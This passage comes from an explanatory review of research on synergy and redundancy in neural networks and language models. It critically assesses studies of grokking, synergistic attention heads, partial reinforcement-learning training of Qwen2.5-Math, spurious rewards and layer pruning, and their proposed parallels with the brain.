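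An experiment from Mediano's own group did select networks for a related property. Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, used networks with fixed internal connections, modelled on the wiring between 100 regions of the human cortex. Only the output connections learned. The networks forecast chaotic systems, such as the Lorenz equations, and the team measured how emergent each forecast was:

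ψ = information the forecast carries about its own next value − sum of the information each neuron carries about that value

A positive ψ is sufficient evidence of synergy. The researchers evolved ten populations of 100 networks for 3,000 generations, keeping and varying the settings of the best performers. ψ rose when they selected for accurate forecasts, and forecasts became more accurate, apart from brief setbacks, when they selected for high ψ instead.

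The second result comes closest to showing that synergy helps. But selection changed the networks' settings, and the new settings could have improved ψ and accuracy independently. Like the older Φ, ψ can also rise just because redundancy falls. Forecasting a chaotic system is also different from learning several unlike tasks.

Proca and colleagues suggest that synergy may rise because a small network has to pack more information into few neurons. If so, a larger network might learn the same tasks with less synergy. They doubled the layer size only for the logic gates, so this is untested on the other tasks. The link to the brain's synergistic core is also loose, because the brain studies measured a different quantity, the persistent synergy between regions and their own future.

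### What other researchers found during training

Independent studies do not show synergy simply rising as networks learn. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, asked how many neurons one must observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the correct answer:

C = Σ (share of the information in each part × fewest neurons that reveal that part)

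C ranges from 1, when single neurons reveal everything, to the number of neurons in the layer, when only the whole layer reveals anything. The team trained 20 networks to recognise handwritten digits and analysed layers of five neurons, small enough for a full decomposition. C fell during training and from each layer to the next. It also fell in networks that classified photographs, ending close to 1.

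The result doesn't seem to depend on giving each digit its own output neuron, which rewards simple codes. When the researchers gave the digits a binary code instead, C rose briefly and then fell below the complexity of the output code itself.

Ehrlich's finding rules out a general rule that better-trained networks are more synergistic, but it does not directly contradict Proca and colleagues. Ehrlich's networks learned only one task, and the analysis measured information about the correct answer, not about the next layer. A network could combine its inputs early on and then make the result easy to read from single neurons.

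Ehrlich and colleagues also object to measuring small groups of neurons within a larger layer, because information that looks synergistic in a pair may be available from a single neuron outside the pair. Proca and colleagues found similar trends when they analysed whole layers, which partly addresses this objection for their logic gates.

Synergy can also rise and then fall. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024), Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later succeeds on new ones. They trained five copies of a small network to add numbers modulo 97, so that sums start again from zero at 97. They grouped each network's 250 hidden neurons into ten clusters and calculated O-information, which is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does.

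Synergy peaked before the networks generalised, then fell as accuracy on new examples rose. The researchers think the networks first combine features and then prune unnecessary combinations. Synergy was lower in settings that prevented grokking (delayed generalisation), so they proposed an early peak in synergy as a predictor of grokking.

That proposal needs a stricter test, because any quantity that changes while a network memorises will change before grokking. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026), a study of synchronisation in grokking, makes this point, and all 179 of its runs that grokked had memorised their training data first. Clauw and colleagues also report causal evidence, which they call preliminary. When they trained the synergistic clusters in isolation, the clusters grokked sooner than the full network at one setting, but the remaining neurons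 did not perform much worse.

Theorists disagree about whether systems shift towards synergy or redundancy as they learn or become more capable. Riedl and Rosas propose that, when resources are limited, systems shift from redundancy towards synergy as they become more capable. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking* (2025) suggests that learning may move a network from disordered, synergistic states to structured, redundant ones. For memory networks, *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) treats redundancy as the quantity to maximise. Different tasks may favour different kinds of information, which would fit Proca's results.

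Two studies from 2026 give the synergy hypothesis partial support. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained networks on three simulated physical systems and tested them on three others. Their version of ψ fell and then rose during training, ending higher for harder tasks, while prediction error fell steadily. The measure followed a similar curve in neural recordings from eight rats learning a maze. Rajpal and Goodman say it is unclear whether this emergence is necessary for generalisation.

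Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, used ΦID to measure emergence in agents that learned by trial and error in six environments. Emergence during the first fifth of training predicted final reward better than any one of five standard measures, such as entropy. It did worse than all five combined in four environments, equally well in one and better in one. Adding it to the five improved predictions in three environments. Pigozzi and Levin have not established that emergence drives learning.

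Neither study repeats the comparison between congruent and incongruent tasks, which is central to Proca's argument. Repeating it in larger networks would require comparable untrained networks as a baseline. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) finds that synergy is prevalent in large systems generally, so high synergy in a large trained network would mean little on its own.

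## Measurements and interventions in large language models

In January 2026, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, including Luppi and Rosas, applied the ranking method from the 2022 brain study to large language models. Besides mapping synergy, the team removed parts of the models, added noise to them and trained selected parts separately, so the study tests what the synergistic core does more directly than any brain scan.

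### From brain regions to attention heads

All the models in the study are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads first collect information from the preceding text. Each head compares the current token with the text so far, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of vectors that represent the tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Some models replace the single MLP with many MLPs, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them.

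The team treated each attention head as the counterpart of a brain region, except in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they used the model's experts. They wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: grammar correction, parts of speech, arithmetic, common sense, imaginative writing and social understanding. The easiest tasks included correcting "He go to school every day", while others included inventing a sport suited to Mars and writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. The models generated 100 tokens in response to each prompt, and each token counted as one time step.

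ΦID needs a single number per unit at each step. The team used the length (L2 norm) of the unit's output vector, which for a head is:

a(t) = ‖ softmax(q Kᵀ / √d) V ‖

Here q is the head's query for the current token, K and V hold the keys and values of the tokens the head can attend to, and d is the size of the head. The softmax function produces the attention weights.

The norm, or length, of an attention head's output vector doesn't capture the vector's direction. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens whose value vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 4). Its output is (3, 1), which has a length of about 3.16. If the weights swap, the output becomes (1, 3), which has the same length but carries mostly the other token's information. Synergy between two heads therefore means that the lengths of their outputs jointly predict their later lengths. It doesn't show that the heads combine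 the information they carry. The authors acknowledge that the norm is a simplification.

| Choice | Brain study (2022) | Language-model study (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One of 232 regions | Attention head or expert |
| Signal | Blood oxygen | Length of the output vector |
| Time step | 0.72 seconds | One token |
| Recording | About 15 minutes per person | 100 tokens per reply |
| Activity | Rest | Replies to prompts in six categories |
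| Measures | Persistent synergy and redundancy | The same |

The analogy between brains and transformers is weakest in its treatment of time. A brain region's present activity can directly affect its own next state. In a transformer, a head's output for one token can directly affect only higher layers when the model processes the next token. It can affect its own layer and the layers below only through the word the model generates. When a head's past activity predicts its future activity, the cause must therefore be the text or other inputs that both moments share. Neuroskeptic's worry about brain regions that merely share an input is more serious here, because every head processes the same text. The paper notes that transformers permit other definitions of time. Following a single token from layer to layer, for example, might produce a different map.

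The study's methods section gives I_min as the redundancy rule, while Riedl and Rosas give MMI. MMI is more likely, because the study cites the ΦID code from Mediano's lab and Rosas co-wrote both papers. The documentation of the code's main function, Imperial Mind Lab's *phyid.calculate.calc_PhiID*, lists Gaussian data and MMI as the defaults. If so, the problem with non-Gaussian data returns, because a vector's length cannot be negative and therefore cannot strictly follow a Gaussian distribution. The Gaussian defence of the brain results does not automatically apply to this study.

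### A synergistic core in the middle layers

In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, heads in the middle layers ranked high for synergy relative to redundancy, while heads in the early and late layers ranked low. The experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern.

This consistency across four model families and two kinds of unit matters more than the existence of high-ranking units. The pattern was absent from randomly initialised networks and formed gradually across successive training snapshots of Pythia-1B. The transformer architecture and the ranking procedure therefore do not produce the core by themselves.

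However, training gives the middle layers many other distinctive properties. According to the paper, researchers broadly agree that early layers assemble tokens into local features and late layers prepare the next token. Any property that peaks in the middle of a trained model would match the synergy map, just as any two smooth brain maps tend to correlate.

The synergy network was more efficient and the redundancy network more modular, as Luppi and colleagues had found in the brain. In the brain data, efficiency mostly reflected the strength of the synergy links, so this resemblance may add little to the basic finding.

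Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare the early layers to sensory cortex, the late layers to motor cortex and the middle layers to association cortex, which combines information from several sources. This comparison is reasonable because redundancy is high at the input and output ends of both systems. They also match the heads that most affect a model's performance with the brain regions that differ most between humans and other primates. This parallel is weaker because it compares the effects of damage with evolutionary change, and a region can change a great deal in evolution without being the one whose loss does the most harm.

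Riedl and Rosas describe this kind of pairwise analysis as "blind to high-order" synergy and call for a null model, meaning comparison data without the interactions of interest. They also warn that simple estimates of mutual information are too high in limited samples, which inflates the measured synergy. That bias should distort the heads' ranks less than the raw values, because all heads in a model have recordings of the same length.

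### Removing heads and adding noise

To test whether the core affects behaviour, the team switched off heads one after another, either from the highest synergy-redundancy rank downwards or in random order. They measured how far each removal shifted the model's predictions for the next token:

Behaviour divergence = average over tokens of Σ p(x) log [p(x) / p′(x)]

The sum is over all possible next tokens x, where p(x) is the intact model's probability for x and p′(x) is the damaged model's. If the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the damaged one gives both 0.5, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. Both models received the text that the intact model had written, so an early change in the damaged model's output could not alter its later input and exaggerate the effect.

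Removing heads in order of synergy changed the output more than removing them at random. A large change does not necessarily make an answer worse, since there are many good ways to write a dialogue or invent a holiday. The team therefore also added noise to groups of heads and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads lowered the scores most.

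These results show that the high-ranked heads matter, but not that they matter because of their synergy, since rank varies with depth and the controls did not match heads by layer. Removing heads by synergy concentrates the damage in the middle layers and may disable some of them entirely, whereas random removal spreads it over the whole model and leaves some working heads in every layer. A fair comparison would remove the same number of heads from each layer and vary only their synergy.

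### Training half of the heads

The training experiment provides the study's strongest evidence. The team trained one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on MATH problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives rewards. They trained only the more synergistic half of the heads in one condition, the more redundant half in another, and a random half in a third. Each condition had five runs of 5,000 steps, with eight attempted answers per step.

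The synergistic half produced better MATH scores than the random half (g about 1.4) and the redundant half (g about 5.0). Here, g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread between runs. With five runs on each side, a g of 1.4 is close to the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and plausible values range from just above zero to about 2.7. The evidence for an advantage over the redundant half is much stronger. Neither value shows how many more problems the model solved. If scores varied by half a percentage point between runs, a g of 1.4 would be a difference of 0.7 points.

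For every run, the team evaluated six checkpoints between steps 2,500 and 5,000 on MATH and reported the best one. Selecting checkpoints by their test scores inflates the results and favours the condition whose scores vary more. The best of six independent scores is on average about 1.3 standard deviations above their mean. If the standard deviation were one point in one condition and half a point in another, selection alone would give the first an advantage of more than half a point. This could affect the comparison with the random half, but it is unlikely to explain a g of 5.0.

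Depth could explain both comparisons. Suppose all the high-synergy heads are in the middle half of the layers, and training helps only there. The synergistic half then contains all the useful heads, a random half contains about 50% of them, and the redundant half contains none. Training the synergistic half would help most, and training the redundant half would help least, with the random half in between, as in the experiment, even if synergy within a layer made no difference.

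Other studies make this explanation plausible, because they found that the middle layers are important for reinforcement learning without measuring synergy:

- In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), researchers used GRPO, the same reinforcement-learning method, on the related model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The largest reorganisation took place around layer 12, while the early and late layers stayed comparatively stable.
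- In *Learning to Foresee* (2026), interventions in the middle layers brought the largest gains in reasoning, and those at the bottom and top brought smaller ones.
- *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) covers models that process images as well as text. Freezing the late layers during training removed much of the benefit, whereas freezing the early layers gave better results than training the whole model.

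The useful region differs between these studies, and the last one places it between the middle and the end. Still, choosing heads from the middle of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B without calculating synergy might have produced much the same result.

The analysis of heads also leaves out MLPs, which the authors acknowledge hold a significant share of a transformer's parameters. The map partly covers MLPs, because the experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite are MLPs, but the training experiment does not. *Learning to Foresee* locates the updates relevant to reasoning mainly in the MLPs of the middle layers, so the synergistic heads could be a minor part of what improves when a whole model learns to reason.

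### Why supervised training showed no difference

When the team instead used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example solutions, the synergistic half had no advantage. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues interpret the contrast as evidence that the core supports generalisation, citing work that argues supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. Riedl and Rosas go further, suggesting that synergistic representations "require reinforcement-driven optimization to unlock".

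Finding no significant difference in a small experiment does not establish that there is none. To support the contrast, the team would have to show that the synergistic half's advantage was significantly larger under reinforcement learning than under supervised training. The training and test problems also came from the same dataset, MATH, so the experiment measured success on new problems of a familiar kind, not transfer to a different kind of task.

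The contrast is nonetheless hard to dismiss as a side effect of how each method distributes its training signal across layers. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) reports that the top 30% of layers carried over 80% of the signal in supervised fine-tuning, but only 35.7% under GRPO. On that basis, the choice of heads should matter more in supervised training, the opposite of what Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found. But the size of the signal is a poor guide to a layer's value, since reducing the capacity of layers with a weak signal still lowered accuracy in the same experiments.

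### The trouble with Qwen2.5-Math

The choice of model creates a separate problem, because Qwen2.5-Math improves under reinforcement learning even when the rewards make no sense. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the 7-billion-parameter version with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
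| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Selected incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random rewards | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model in the synergy study, also improved with random rewards, but only after about 100 steps. Models from the Llama and OLMo families gained little from such rewards or got worse.

Much of the 1.5B model's improvement may also come from better formatting of its answers. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single problem. Only 8.6 of those 37.6 percentage points went beyond correcting the format.

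Researchers disagree about why meaningless rewards work. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much each update can change the model. Clipping can amplify the model's existing habits, such as writing its reasoning as code. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the gains to contamination, meaning the benchmark's problems were already in the training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved performance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds a third explanation, model strength, and treats the question as open, partly because gains have since appeared in models outside the Qwen family.

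Every condition started from the same model, so none of this explains away the difference between the synergistic and redundant halves, but it changes what the difference may mean. The synergistic heads could be the best place to learn new mathematics, or to bring out correct formatting, code-like reasoning and remembered answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the memorisation in Qwen2.5-Math models to layers 18–20, with large adjustments in the layers after them. Interfering with this circuit worsened results on contaminated benchmarks but not on clean ones, so how much a model benefits from memory could depend on where the trained heads are.

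*Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including meaningless rewards as a control. The synergy study's training experiment did neither. The contamination findings affect the noise experiment less, because answers to the team's own prompts also shifted when MATH scores dropped.

### Can engineers remove the middle layers?

Several studies have found that engineers can prune or skip middle layers of language models with little loss of performance. This conflicts with the view that synergy is fragile and concentrated in the middle layers, since removing those layers should then do great damage. One of the studies, ShortGPT, describes the layers of language models as more redundant than expected. It uses "redundant" to mean dispensable, whereas in ΦID the word means that units duplicate information. The conflict remains despite this difference, because removing a layer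 whose heads duplicate one another's information should do less damage than removing one whose heads depend on each other.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues reply that the pruning studies may have used tasks that don't require much integration. Two other papers support the idea that the choice of task matters. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing a single layer could severely damage performance in mathematics and programming, while summarising was comparatively robust. Pruning layers near the middle also harmed basic arithmetic when the model did not have to write out its reasoning. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive to the pruning of more layers on mathematics questions than on a test of common sense.

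This supports the reply's point that simple benchmarks can hide damage, but it doesn't show that the damage comes from lost synergy. Elementary arithmetic doesn't obviously require integrating distant sources of information, and performance on the mathematics questions also fell when researchers removed early layers, where synergy should be low. The layers whose removal broke arithmetic also differed between models: they were deeper layers in Qwen and mid-depth layers in Llama. Pruning a layer removes its MLP along with its attention heads, so the experiments cannot isolate the units that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked.

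Riedl and Rosas extend the reply into a broader conjecture that language models can pass difficult exams but fail simple puzzles because they struggle when the answer depends on considering several facts together. Their example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Walking seems sensible over such a short distance, but the car has to be there to be washed. They predict that accuracy will fall as tasks require more synergy, even among tasks that people find equally difficult. Comparing such tasks would separate the effect of synergy from that of ordinary difficulty.

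They also conjecture that writing out intermediate steps before answering might let a model solve a problem in stages, with less synergy at each step. They suggest comparing the synergy-redundancy ranks of a reasoning model and a base model, but that comparison cannot work as it stands because the ranks average zero in every model. Researchers would need to compare the amounts of synergy instead, controlling for total information.

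### Predictions for the brain

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also use the language models to make predictions about people. Because the core forms during training, they expect the brain's core to develop over time rather than be present from the start, and they cite preliminary evidence from infants. They also expect diseases to affect the core regions especially, since synergy is fragile, and say this fits frontotemporal dementia and the loss of synapses in Alzheimer's disease. Both predictions have some support, but many theories of the brain would also predict that association cortex develops late and is vulnerable.

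Their third, more distinctive prediction is that disrupting the synergistic core with stimulation should impair a person's ability to apply a learned rule in a new context, but not to perform the original task. This does not quite follow from the experiments on language models, in which disrupting the core changed replies to ordinary prompts and lowered scores on a standard benchmark. No experiment compared a learned task with its transfer to a new setting, so a clear result in people would provide evidence that the model experiments have not.

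The study mentions consciousness when it compares damage to synergistic heads with the vulnerability of high-synergy brain regions during anaesthesia and after brain injury, but it does not argue that language models are conscious. In the models, the team disabled the heads and observed a change in behaviour, whereas the brain researchers observed a change in integration in people who had lost consciousness through a drug or an injury. The brain researchers measured that change mainly with Φ_R, while the language-model study ranked units by persistent synergy and redundancy. The brain researchers do not treat synergy or Φ_R as identical to consciousness, so a synergistic core in a language model is not evidence that the model has experiences.
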